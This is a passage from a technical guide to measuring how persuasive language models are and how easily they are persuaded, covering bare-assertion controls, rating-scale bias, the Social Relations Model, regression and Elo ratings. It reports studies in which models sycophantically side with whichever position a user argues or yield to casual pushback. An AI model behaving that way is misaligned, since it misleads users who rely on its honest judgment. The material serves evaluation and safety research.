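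Suppose that, averaged over both sides, target X moves 1.5 points under argument and 1.2 under bare assertion, while target Y moves 0.8 and 0.1. Y is more susceptible to argument, which adds 0.7 points to its shift beyond bare assertion but only 0.3 to X's. X still moves almost twice as far as Y in an ordinary persuasion test because it is more susceptible to bare assertion.

The purpose of the test determines which of these matters. Someone about to deploy X should worry about the whole 1.5-point shift, since anyone can produce most of it without skill. Y is more useful for comparing persuaders because a larger share of its shift depends on what the persuader writes.

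Tan and colleagues found both kinds of target among nine models released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the percentage of initial answers that targets changed after three messages:

| Targets | Message promotes | Bare assertion | Evidence | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | a wrong answer | 32.2 | 40.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | the right answer | 78.1 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
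| Seven small open models | a wrong answer | 76.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 |
| Seven small open models | the right answer | 84.4 | 82.7 | 81.2 |

With the two GPT models, a wrong assertion alone achieved 32 points, and evidence added about 9 more. With the open models, evidence added nothing, and appeals to fear or guilt did worse than no appeal. A persuader tested only on these open models would have earned a high score with almost no opportunity to show skill.

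The GPT models also changed far more answers when the bare assertion was true than when it was false, a difference that politeness alone would not produce. Part of this difference may come from the choice of questions, since a target received true assertions only on questions it had initially answered wrong, and it was probably less confident in those answers.

That choice of questions also complicates comparisons between targets. GPT-4o initially got 56% of the knowledge questions right and Mistral-7B-v0.2 got 24%, so the two models received misleading messages about different sets of questions. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models answered correctly. It would also include a condition with no messages, because a model will change some of the answers it guessed even if no one tries to persuade it.

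A better persuader could produce a larger gain from argument. Tan and colleagues prepared the messages in advance, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, so none of them responded to the target's objections.

Some movement under bare assertion is also arguably reasonable, because someone's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a target thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true (odds of 1.5 to 1) and that people make such claims three times as often when they are true as when they are false. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, hearing the claim should raise the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so a reasonable target would move 22 points on the assertion alone.

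*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) separates this kind of updating from sycophancy by changing whose opinion the target hears. In one condition the prompt contains no opinion, in another an unnamed third party predicts the outcome, and in the last the user does. The third party's opinion should carry about as much information as the user's, so the paper counts any extra movement toward the user's opinion as sycophancy. It reports such movement in several models, on tasks that included forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral. This method may underestimate sycophancy, because a target might take the mention of a third party's view as a hint about the user's own. An evaluator can add the third-party condition to a persuasion test by attributing the bare assertion to somebody outside the conversation.

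### When sycophancy changes the ranking of persuaders

If target X moves 1.2 points for anyone who asserts a claim, those 1.2 points are part of X's target effect. Even very strong sycophancy therefore doesn't affect the ranking of persuaders, as long as it is the same for every persuader and doesn't push targets to the end of the scale.

The upper limit of a rating scale often hides part of the difference between persuaders. A target that starts at 3 on a five-point scale can rise by only 2 points. If bare assertion already moves it 1.4 points, a weak persuader whose arguments would add 0.3 produces a total shift of 1.7. A strong persuader whose arguments would add 1.0 should produce a shift of 2.4, but the scale limits it to 2.0. The measured difference between the two is then 0.3 points instead of 0.7, and with a slightly more sycophantic target it would be zero.

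Sycophancy can also vary by persuader. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that casual user feedback swayed models more than formal criticism, even when the casual feedback gave no justification. Two persuaders with equally good arguments could therefore score differently because one writes more casually. The extra shift would be counted in that model's persuader effect, or in the pairing effect if only some targets respond to the style.

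An evaluator can test whether a persuader's manner affects its results by asking each persuader to write assertions without supporting arguments, then comparing how far those assertions shift targets' beliefs. If one persuader's assertions work better than the others', its manner explains part of its lead. Whether to subtract that part depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In a safety assessment, a model that persuades through tone is as dangerous as one that persuades through reasoning, so the report should keep the unadjusted score.

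Kim and Khashabi also found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when it came as a user's follow-up than when they evaluated both positions side by side. This suggests another control, in which the evaluator shows a fresh copy of the target the case for each side after the debate and asks which is stronger. A shift that appears only in the conversation has more to do with the exchange than with the arguments.

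A longer debate can reveal sycophancy that direct questions miss. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who took one side of each topic for five turns and the opposite side in a separate conversation. A judge model then read the assistant's last reply. The median assistant sided with the user in both conversations on 50% of topics when the user kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued without asking.

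The change varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick went from 34% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 5% to 8%, and Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%. A panel of targets could therefore contain some models that almost any debater can lead to either side and others that hold their position or argue back.

Nogueira and colleagues call this pattern sycophancy, but the algebra above shows that the persuader's arguments could also produce it. A target that responds to good reasons would be persuaded by a skilled debater arguing either side, and the study has no bare-assertion condition to separate the two explanations. Because the judge scored the assistant's reply to the user, some of the agreement may also be politeness that would not appear in a hidden probe.

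They also found that the simulated user's debating skill seemed to matter when the assistant already had an opinion, but not when it started out neutral. If this holds more widely, tests on claims where the target has no view will make strong and weak persuaders look alike, even when the scale has room to show a difference. Claims that the target initially rejects would separate them better.

### Dividing by the room to move

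Bozdag and colleagues normalise change by dividing each rise by the largest rise possible from the starting score, and each fall by the largest fall possible. This makes targets with different starting scores easier to compare, but it can rank a smaller change above a larger one. A rise from 4 to 5 scores 1.0, while a rise from 2 to 4 scores only 0.67.

The formula can also turn random variation into apparent persuasion, because it treats rises and falls differently:

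| Starting score | One point up | One point down | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| 3 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.33 | +0.33 |

A target that starts at 4 and then randomly moves up or down a point, with equal probability, averages +0.33, the same score as a target that a persuader reliably moves from 2 to 3. A target that starts at 2 and varies in the same way averages −0.33, as if the persuader had pushed it the wrong way. Bozdag and colleagues report that their targets' opening scores on subjective claims clustered at 2 and 4, where these errors occur. The errors cancel if a target starts equally often at each, but the average opening score ranged from 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 3.41 for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of their targets gave steady answers, so the bias was probably small for them, but it could be considerable for a noisy model such as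 Llama-3.1-8B.

Having the persuader argue both sides from the same starting belief also removes this bias. When the persuader argues against the claim and the target starts at 4, a one-point drop scores +0.33 and a one-point rise scores −1.00. The average is −0.33, which cancels the +0.33 average from arguing for the claim.

A target that starts at 5 can't score above zero in a test that only argues for the claim, however open it is to persuasion. The evaluator should leave such claims out or have the persuader argue against them. Publishing the raw changes next to the normalised ones, as Bozdag and colleagues do, also helps. If two targets swap ranks between the raw and normalised results, the data don't support a firm conclusion about which is more susceptible.

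### Targets with an explicit belief state

PersuasionTrace, Moore and colleagues' system for measuring belief changes turn by turn, includes a target whose belief is a number in a program. For each claim, they drew up a small Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, the target's belief that social media are making people stupid might depend on its belief that short videos reduce attention spans, so evidence for the second belief also strengthens the first.

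An LLM first splits each persuasive message into separate points, identifies which beliefs each point concerns, and rates how strongly it supports the persuader's side and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then raises or lowers the probabilities, giving more weight to the type of appeal that this target responds to. Finally, an LLM writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. The evaluator reads the belief directly from the network, so a polite reply doesn't distort the score.

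The researchers compared this target with an ordinary LLM in the same role and with an LLM whose prompt described the network. They then replaced GPT-5's arguments with the naive persuader's one-sentence assertions. On the 0-to-1 scale, the ordinary LLM moved an average of 0.08 further under the assertions than under the arguments, and the LLM with the description moved 0.10 further. In one case, a target's belief changed by less than 0.01 under GPT-5's arguments and by 0.89 under the repeated sentence. The network target, by contrast, moved 0.07 less under the assertions.

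The ranking of persuaders depended heavily on the target. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five commercial and open models from early 2026, running 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and target. The naive persuader came second of six against the ordinary LLM and first against the LLM with the description, but last against the network target. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive against the network than against either LLM.

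Without the naive persuader in the table, the results from the two LLM targets would have looked like a normal ranking of five models. An evaluator can add the same check to any crossed design by treating bare assertion as one more persuader. In the earlier grid of 15 models and 15 topics, each argued both ways, this adds 450 conversations, and no model has to write the persuader's side.

The evidence that the network target behaves like a person is weaker. A judge model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness on average, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for both LLM targets. But when the researchers started each target with a particular person's beliefs and compared the outcome with that person's own, the three targets had nearly identical errors, from 0.143 to 0.145. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result. The network target's resistance to bare assertion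 is also partly built in, because its rule gives little weight to a message with no supporting points. An LLM still decides how strong each point is.

This kind of target stands in for a human audience, so it can help to assess persuaders that will talk to people. But measuring how easily a deployed model such as GPT-4o is swayed requires using that model as the target, with hidden probes and a bare-assertion control.

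## Estimating separate persuader and target effects from a crossed table

Each cell of a crossed table holds the average belief shift for one persuader-target pair, after controls have removed drift. If the evaluator wants only the effect of argument, the controls must also remove the effect of bare assertion. In a round robin without self-pairs, the evaluator must correct the row and column averages before using them as persuader and target scores.

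### The model in symbols

Let *y*ᵢⱼₖ be the belief shift in the *k*-th conversation in which model *i* tries to persuade model *j*. The additive model is:

**yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ**

The terms on the right are the overall average μ, the persuader effect αᵢ, the target effect βⱼ, the pairing effect γᵢⱼ and the noise εᵢⱼₖ in that one conversation.

A model that plays both roles has a separate α and β, and the equation assumes no relationship between them.

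The data don't determine unique values for these numbers without a further rule. For example, adding 10 points to μ and subtracting 10 from every α leaves each predicted shift the same. The usual rule is that the persuader effects and the target effects each sum to zero, so that zero means "average for this table". The pairing effects also sum to zero along each row and each column, since anything shared by all of a persuader's pairings belongs in its α.

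With 15 models, the rule leaves 14 free persuader effects and 14 free target effects, because the fifteenth of each must cancel the sum of the other 14. Together with μ, that makes 29 numbers to describe the 210 cells of a full round robin. The other 181 degrees of freedom can be used to measure how far the pairs depart from what the averages predict.

### The Social Relations Model

Psychologists developed this analysis for groups of people. Warner, Kenny and Stoto published the original method in 1979 in *A New Round Robin Analysis of Variance for Social Interaction Data*. *Round robin analysis of variance* (Warner, 1980) describes a computer program for it and gives two typical uses: ratings of how attractive each member of a small group finds every other member, and the share of time each person speaks in two-person conversations. David Kenny developed the general framework, the Social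 Relations Model (SRM), with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s.

The SRM divides a result into an *actor effect*, a *partner effect* and a *relationship effect*. If Ann smiles a lot at Bob, she may smile at everyone (actor), everyone may smile at Bob (partner), or she may smile at Bob in particular (relationship). In a persuasion test, these are the persuader effect, the target effect and the pairing effect. The word "target" can cause confusion because, according to the encyclopedia entry *Social Relations Model*, researchers who study perceptions rather than actions use it for the person being judged and call the person judging the perceiver.

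The SRM also describes two ways the roles can be linked. Kenny calls the first *generalized reciprocity*, where people who like others in general may also be liked in general. In a persuasion table, this is the correlation between the models' persuader effects and their target effects, which shows whether strong persuaders are harder or easier to persuade. The second is *dyadic reciprocity*, the correlation between the two relationship effects within a pair. If GPT-4o moves Llama more than expected from their averages, dyadic reciprocity describes whether Llama also moves GPT-4o more than expected.

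An evaluator can use the SRM to rank persuaders by their individual effects or to answer questions about models in general, such as how much persuaders differ. For the general questions, the SRM treats the tested models as a sample from a larger population and estimates the variance of their effects. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, says that the variance is of interest rather than any particular actor's effect. A developer assessing one new model is interested in that model's effect, but still needs the variance to judge how unusual the model is.

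### Telling a pairing effect from noise

With only one conversation per pair, no calculation can separate γᵢⱼ from εᵢⱼₖ. Warner's program accepts a single observation per cell, but it then can't test some of the interaction effects.

Suppose instead that a grid has four conversations in every cell. After the evaluator subtracts the overall average and the persuader and target effects, the cell averages still have a variance of 20 squared points. The variance among conversations within a cell is 60, so an average of four has a noise variance of 60 / 4 = 15. Noise therefore accounts for 15 of the 20, and pairing effects account for the other 5, a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With one conversation per cell, the leftover variance would have been 65, and the evaluator could not have known that only 5 of it came from the pairings. Sadab and colleagues used four or six games per pairing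 in their negotiation tournament to separate pairing effects from noise.

Which repeats are needed depends on the question. If GPT-4o tries to persuade Llama in 30 conversations, arguing each side of 15 topics once, the conversations repeat the pair but never the same side of a topic. They can show whether GPT-4o moves Llama unusually far across topics in general, but not whether it does so on one topic, such as school uniforms. That would take several conversations between the two models on that topic.

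Kenny describes another solution: measure the same thing in two ways and treat whatever the measures share as a real relationship effect. An evaluator could compare the target's change on a rating scale with its change on a hidden multiple-choice probe. If the same pairs stand out on both, the rating scale alone did not produce the pattern. But both measures follow the same conversation, so a conversation that went well by luck would raise both. This method therefore works best when combined with repeats.

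### Why row averages are unfair when no model meets itself

In this invented round robin, four models argue with one another. The shifts contain no noise and no pairing effects.

| Belief shift | Target J | Target K | Target L | Target M | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader J | – | 17 | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Persuader K | 35 | – | 29 | 23 | 29 |
| Persuader L | 26 | 8 | – | 14 | 16 |
| Persuader M | 20 | 2 | 14 | – | 12 |
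| Column average | 27 | 9 | 24 | 20 | 20 |

K's row average is 6 points higher than J's, although both models move L by 29 points and M by 23. The whole difference comes from the remaining cell in each row, where J and K try to persuade each other. J is the easiest model to persuade and K is the hardest. Since neither is tested against itself, K's average includes an easier set of targets than J's.

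The size of this bias follows from the rule that target effects sum to zero. Model *i* meets every target except itself. Because all *n* target effects add up to zero, the other *n* − 1 must add up to −βᵢ, and their average is −βᵢ/(n−1). The same reasoning applies to the columns. Leaving out noise and pairing effects, and writing Rᵢ for the row mean, Cᵢ for the column mean and G for the grand mean:

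**Rᵢ = G + αᵢ − βᵢ/(n−1)**

**Cᵢ = G + βᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1)**

A gullible model therefore looks like a weaker persuader than it is, and a strong persuader looks less gullible than it is.

Two equations with two unknowns are enough to find both effects. The second gives βᵢ = (Cᵢ − G) + αᵢ/(n−1). Putting this into the first and collecting the terms in αᵢ gives:

**αᵢ × [1 − 1/(n−1)²] = (Rᵢ − G) + (Cᵢ − G)/(n−1)**

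The bracket on the left equals n(n−2)/(n−1)². Dividing by it produces the correction:

**persuader effect = [(n−1)²/(n(n−2))] · row mean + [(n−1)/(n(n−2))] · column mean − [(n−1)/(n−2)] · grand mean**

For the target effect, the row mean and the column mean change places.

With four models, the three weights are 9/8, 3/8 and 3/2. The correction recovers the tie between J and K. J's persuader effect is 9/8 × 23 + 3/8 × 27 − 3/2 × 20 = 6, and K's is 9/8 × 29 + 3/8 × 9 − 3/2 × 20 = 6.

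Real tables contain noise and pairing effects, so the results are then estimates. In a complete round robin with equal numbers of conversations per pair, they are the same estimates that an ordinary least-squares regression would give. Kenny's page includes a six-person round robin that a reader can use to check the formula:

| Actor | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C | Partner D | Partner E | Partner F | Row mean | Column mean | Actor effect |
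|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.208 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −1.625 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.167 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.208 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 3.0 | 4.4 | −1.083 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 | – | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.875 |

The column mean in each line is the average score that the person received as a partner, and the grand mean is 4.1. For person A, the formula gives 25/24 × 5.4 + 5/24 × 3.4 − 5/4 × 4.1 = 1.208, and it also reproduces Kenny's other five published effects. C and D have the same row mean, but C's actor effect is slightly higher because C received higher scores as a partner than D did. Nobody is paired with themselves, so C's row mean leaves out a better partner than D's does.

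The missing self-pairs also distort the correlation between the two roles. Each model's β lowers its row average and its α lowers its column average, so the two averages tend to correlate negatively even if persuading and being persuaded are unrelated. If the effects are unrelated and have equal variance, the expected correlation between row and column averages is about −0.14 with 15 models and −0.47 with five. An evaluator who skipped the correction in a small round robin could easily conclude that good persuaders are hard to persuade when the two are unrelated. The five-by-five table of Bozdag and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes self-pairs, though those cells may be unusual for other reasons.

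### The correction applied to fifteen models

Lech Mazur's persuasion benchmark (2026) is a round robin of 15 models with 6,296 completed conversations, or about 30 for each ordered pair. The average belief shift was about 1.117 points. The corrected figures below are calculated from the benchmark's published averages.

With 15 models, the formula becomes simple to apply to each model's distance from the grand mean. The persuader effect is 196/195 (1.005) times the distance of the row average plus 14/195 (0.072) times the distance of the column average. The three models with the highest row averages were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro:

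| Model | Row average, from grand mean | Column average, from grand mean (approximate) | Persuader effect | Target effect (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.593 | −0.39 | +0.568 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.555 | −0.71 | +0.507 | −0.67 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | +0.523 | +0.60 | +0.569 | +0.64 |

The correction moves Seed2.0 Pro from third place to level with GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 drops to third. Seed2.0 Pro was much easier to persuade than the average model, so every other persuader had an easy target that Seed2.0 Pro lacked. Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to persuade and did not have itself as a target. Their target effects differ by about 1.3 points. One fourteenth of that difference, 0.094 points, is the full amount by which the correction moves Seed2.0 Pro relative to Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.032 behind to 0.062 ahead.

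Corrections of this size hardly affect comparisons between models at opposite ends of a table, but they can change the order at the top, where models are often only a few hundredths of a point apart and where developers and journalists are most likely to quote the ranking. The difference of 0.001 between Seed2.0 Pro and GPT-5.4 is far too small to rank one above the other.

Across all 15 models, accounting for the empty self-pairs weakens the correlation between persuading and being persuadable from about −0.44 to −0.31. Almost a third of the apparent tendency of strong persuaders to resist persuasion therefore came from those empty pairs. The remaining correlation is weak evidence of any tendency, because its standard approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.71 to +0.24.

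Target effects in the benchmark vary about twice as much as persuader effects, so switching targets tends to change the result more than switching persuaders.

### How much the models really differ

The estimated effects are more spread out than the true ones because each persuader's estimate also includes its pairing effects and noise, averaged over a limited number of targets. Even if all persuaders were equally strong, their estimates would differ.

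In Kenny's six-person example, the variance of the actor effects rises as the groups get smaller. It is 1.772 for the full group in the table above, 1.894 for groups of five from the same data, and 2.112 for groups of four. The people are the same, so a good estimate should not depend on how many partners each one had.

The solution is to estimate what the variance would be with an unlimited number of partners. If *v* is the variance of the relationship effects, including noise, and *c* is the covariance between the two relationship effects within a pair, the amount to subtract is:

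**[(n−1)·v + c] / [n(n−2)]**

In Kenny's data, *v* is about 2.378 and *c* is about −0.689. The correction is (5 × 2.378 − 0.689) / 24, or about 0.466, which reduces the actor variance to 1.306. Groups of four and five people lead to the same corrected figure.

The correction subtracts the same amount from the persuader variance and the target variance, so it removes a larger share of the smaller one. For example, if the estimated target effects have a variance of 2.0, the estimated persuader effects have a variance of 1.0, and the correction is 0.2, the true variances are closer to 1.8 and 0.8. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 2.25. An uncorrected comparison therefore tends to understate how much the more variable role matters.

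The subtraction sometimes produces a negative variance estimate. Kenny explains that this happens when the true variance is close to zero, and that researchers usually report the estimate as zero. A result of zero means differences between the persuaders could not be detected from the table, which does not prove that they are equally strong.

Corrected correlations are also unreliable when a corrected standard deviation is small, because dividing by it can push the correlation beyond 1 or −1. Kenny therefore suggests calculating correlations between actor or partner effects only when those effects explain at least 10% of the total variance. Persuader effects will often fall below this threshold when the target explains most of the outcome. The evaluator can still report how susceptible each model is, but has little basis for saying whether susceptibility correlates with persuasive strength.

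### A regression for uneven tables

The correction formula needs a complete grid, and a thinned round robin lacks many pairs besides the self-pairs. A regression handles these gaps because it estimates all the effects at once and adjusts each persuader for the targets it met. It can also adjust for different starting positions and unevenly distributed topics.

A study of people gives a form that evaluators can adapt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with ordinary online participants, elite debaters and professional canvassers. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The regression, in the notation of the statistical package lme4, was:

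**post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)**

*Post* and *pre* are the ratings after and before the conversation. *Issue* is which of ten proposals the pair discussed, and *group* is the type of persuader, compared with a control conversation about something non-political. *Attempt* counts the participant's earlier conversations. The last two terms are *random intercepts*, which give each persuader and each participant an individual adjustment. The regression treats each set of adjustments as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread.

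The two random intercepts are crossed because one persuader talked to many participants and many participants talked to several persuaders. The pooled analysis of the first three experiments included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 participants, or about four per participant. Without the participant intercept, the analysis would have treated four ratings from one easily persuaded person as independent evidence.

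Using *pre* as a predictor of *post* is more flexible than subtracting one from the other. Subtraction assumes that a target starting 10 points higher will also end 10 points higher, all else equal. Regression estimates that final gap from the data. It may be only 8 points, perhaps because the target had less room to rise or because its first answer was partly random.

For a grid of language models, an evaluator can start from this version:

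**post ~ pre + side + topic + (1 | persuader) + (1 | target) + (1 | persuader:target)**

The ratings must be coded so that a rise always means the target moved toward the persuader's assigned side. *Side* is whether the persuader argued for or against the claim. The final term is the pairing effect, which again takes repeated conversations to estimate. The *attempt* term is unnecessary if every conversation starts in a fresh context, because the target then has no memory of earlier ones. If the outcomes are only wins or losses, a logistic regression can use the same terms, which leads to the Bradley-Terry ratings.

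This simple version treats a model's two roles as unrelated. That was reasonable for Hackenburg and colleagues, because none of their persuaders were also participants. In a round robin, GPT-4o appears both as a persuader and as a target, and the full SRM also estimates the correlation between its two effects and the correlation within each pair. Kenny wrote on his page that maximum likelihood, now the usual way to fit regressions of this kind, was too complex for the SRM at the time. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* has since derived a way to do it. The simpler regression works nearly as well for an evaluator who only wants to rank persuaders, but one who wants to report the correlation between roles needs the full model.

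#### Random or fixed effects

A random intercept pulls each model's estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when the model has fewer conversations. Ignoring pairing effects, the regression multiplies a persuader's raw effect by:

**variance between persuaders / (variance between persuaders + noise variance / number of conversations)**

Suppose the true persuader effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and single conversations have a standard deviation of 1 point. Shrinkage then keeps 97% of the raw effect for a persuader with 420 conversations but only 47% for one with 10 conversations, whose raw lead of 0.60 would become 0.28. This makes a model less likely to top the ranking because of a few lucky conversations. It can also hide a dangerous new model that has had little testing, so a safety report should give the raw estimate and its uncertainty next to the shrunken one.

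A *fixed effect* model estimates each persuader's effect separately, without pulling the estimates toward the average. In a complete grid, this gives the same results as the correction formula.

Hackenburg and colleagues used both methods to look for individual humans who were more persuasive than AI. The AI systems moved participants 13.9 points more than the control did. The highest of the 318 shrunken estimates for human persuaders was 9.9 points. Shrinkage might have pulled an exceptional person's estimate down too far, so the researchers repeated the analysis with fixed effects. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI estimate at the 5% level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone. Together, the two analyses make it unlikely that any of the 318 people could regularly beat the AI systems.

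For the 56 elite debaters, the study's regression estimated a standard deviation between individuals of exactly zero, which is called a *singular fit*. Like Kenny's negative variances, this most likely means that the differences were too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues substituted 0.7 points, the standard deviation from all groups of persuaders combined, and did not claim that the debaters were identical. A grid of 15 similar models could produce the same result, and an evaluator who sees it should not publish a ranking from that regression.

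### What a confidence interval has to resample

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if the evaluator repeated the test, so it depends on what would be different the next time. Software often calculates the interval as if only the conversations would change, in which case it applies to the same models arguing about the same topics. Most published conclusions are broader, because a developer who says that one model is more persuasive than another rarely means only on the 15 topics tested.

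The margin of error for topics in general can be much larger than the one from resampling conversations. Suppose two persuaders in a full round robin have 420 conversations each, and single conversations have a standard deviation of 1 point. Resampling the conversations gives a margin of about ±0.14 points for the difference between the persuaders. Suppose also that each persuader's performance varies by topic, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points around its own average. With 15 topics, the margin for topics in general is ±0.32 points.

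| Design | Margin, same topics | Margin, topics in general |
|---|---|---|
| 15 topics, 420 conversations per persuader | ±0.14 | ±0.32 |
| 15 topics, 4,200 conversations per persuader | ±0.04 | ±0.29 |
| 60 topics, 1,680 conversations per persuader | ±0.07 | ±0.16 |

Running ten times as many conversations on the same topics barely reduces the wider margin. Quadrupling the number of topics halves it and requires less than half as many conversations. If Mazur's benchmark had noise of this size, Seed2.0 Pro's 0.062-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would be well within even the narrower margin.

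To include this uncertainty, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the result many times on randomly redrawn data. With 15 topics, each round draws 15 with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. Each drawn topic brings all its conversations, including both sides and every pair of models. The evaluator recalculates the effects each round and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single conversations instead would include every topic in every round and hide the differences between topics.

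A *topic* term in the regression adjusts only for topics on which every persuader does well or badly, and in a balanced grid those differences cancel anyway when persuaders are compared. The regression also needs a term such as (1 | persuader:topic), because one persuader may be better on taxes and another on school uniforms. The term (1 | target:topic) does the same for targets. Sadab and colleagues point out that researchers already use crossed models of this kind for experiments in which many subjects respond to many items.

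Hackenburg and colleagues treated their ten policy issues as fixed, so their main intervals strictly apply only to those issues. They also calculated AI's advantage over humans on each issue separately, and it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. AI would therefore probably keep an advantage on similar issues, but the size of that advantage is less certain. The issues were also not a random sample of political questions, because the elite debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue most persuasively.

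The choice of targets is another source of uncertainty. Suppose persuader A beats persuader B by 30 points with one target and by 2 points with a second, but loses by 5 points with a third. Its average lead is 9 points. Thousands of conversations could measure all three differences almost exactly, but the lead would still depend on the first target, without which A would trail by 1.5 points. The standard error across the three targets is about 11 points, so the test gives little reason to expect that A would beat B with a fourth.

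Claims about models in general, such as the correlation between models' scores in the two roles, require the evaluator to resample models as well. An ordinary bootstrap is awkward here because it can draw GPT-4o twice, and the table then needs a result for GPT-4o persuading itself. The *jackknife* avoids this by removing one model's row and column at a time and recalculating the result. If the full table of *n* models gives a result T, and the table without model *i* gives Tᵢ, the evaluator calculates n·T − (n−1)·Tᵢ for each model. The standard error is the standard deviation of these *n* values divided by the square root of *n*.

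Warner's program uses the jackknife to test whether each source of variance differs from zero. These tests have *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of participants, not the number of pairs or observations. A grid of 15 models therefore provides only 14 degrees of freedom, even with 210 pairs and thousands of conversations. Warner gives five participants as the minimum for the jackknife and recommends eight or more. By that standard, a five-model grid like the one Bozdag and colleagues used is enough for comparing those five models but too small to support general conclusions about how persuaders and targets differ.

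Sadab and colleagues redraw pairings in their bootstrap but always keep the same 15 agents, and they say the results describe that group, not agents in general. Even a jackknife over models can understate the uncertainty if several models come from one developer, because models with similar training may persuade and yield in similar ways. Leaving out all of a developer's models together shows whether the result depends on them.

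## Using Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings without merging the two roles

Some persuasion tests record only whether a model won or lost. Evaluators can turn these results into ratings like those of chess players, as many language-model leaderboards do. Depending on what counts as a win, a high rating can indicate a strong persuader, a stubborn target or a mixture of the two.

### From wins to ratings

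The Bradley-Terry model gives each contestant *i* a strength θᵢ. The chance that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

**P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))**

The right-hand side is the *logistic function* of θᵢ − θⱼ, so the natural logarithm of *i*'s odds of winning equals θᵢ − θⱼ. Strength is measured in *logits*, and a lead of one logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

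The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths in larger numbers:

**Elo rating = (400 / ln 10) × θ ≈ 173.7 × θ**

| Lead in logits | Lead in Elo points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 2.3 | 400 | 91% |

Software fits the model by searching for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between ratings affect the model's predictions, so adding 100 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged.

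Wins and losses carry less information than graded shifts, because a persuader that moves a target 40 points gets the same win as one that moves it 5. An evaluator who has graded shifts will usually do better with the additive model of persuader and target effects. Ratings suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a target hands over money, and debates in which a judge picks a winner.

### One rating when each model tries to move the other

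Suppose two models each try to persuade the other in separate conversations. A model wins if it persuades its opponent and its opponent fails to persuade it. Winning depends on both how well a model persuades and how well it resists persuasion, so a single rating combines the two abilities.

An invented example shows how much merging the two roles can hide. Each model has a persuader strength *s* and a resistance *r*, both in logits. The chance that model *i* moves model *j* is the logistic function of *s*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ. Model F is a strong persuader but easy to persuade (*s* = 1, *r* = −1). Model G is average in both roles (*s* = 0, *r* = 0), and model H is a weak persuader but hard to persuade (*s* = −1, *r* = 1).

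| Chance of moving the target | Target F | Target G | Target H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader F | – | 73% | 50% |
| Persuader G | 73% | – | 27% |
| Persuader H | 50% | 27% | – |

F persuades G as often as G persuades F, and the other two pairs are also evenly matched. All three models therefore get the same rating, however many contests the evaluator runs. But F is a much stronger persuader than H. F persuades G 73% of the time, while H persuades G 27% of the time, a difference of 2 logits or about 347 Elo points.

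The algebra shows why the rating misses this. Leaving out ties, the odds that *i* wins are *i*'s odds of moving *j* divided by *j*'s odds of moving *i*. In logarithms, that is:

**(sᵢ − rⱼ) − (sⱼ − rᵢ) = (sᵢ + rᵢ) − (sⱼ + rⱼ)**

The contest measures *s* + *r*, which is zero for F, G and H. A fourth model with *s* = 0 and *r* = 1 would rate 174 points above G without being any more persuasive. A safety team using these ratings would treat F and H as equally dangerous.

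A similar trade-off appears in *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), a tournament in which 18 models challenged one another with short programming puzzles. The models took turns as proposer and solver. A proposer scored if it could solve its own puzzle and its opponent could not, and the model with more points won the duel. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 finished with Elo ratings of 1311 and 1280, well within each other's margins of error. But Gemini won 34% of its rounds as proposer, compared with 17% for Opus, and solved 86% of the valid puzzles it received, compared with 92% for Opus. These differences are visible only because the paper also reports results for each role.

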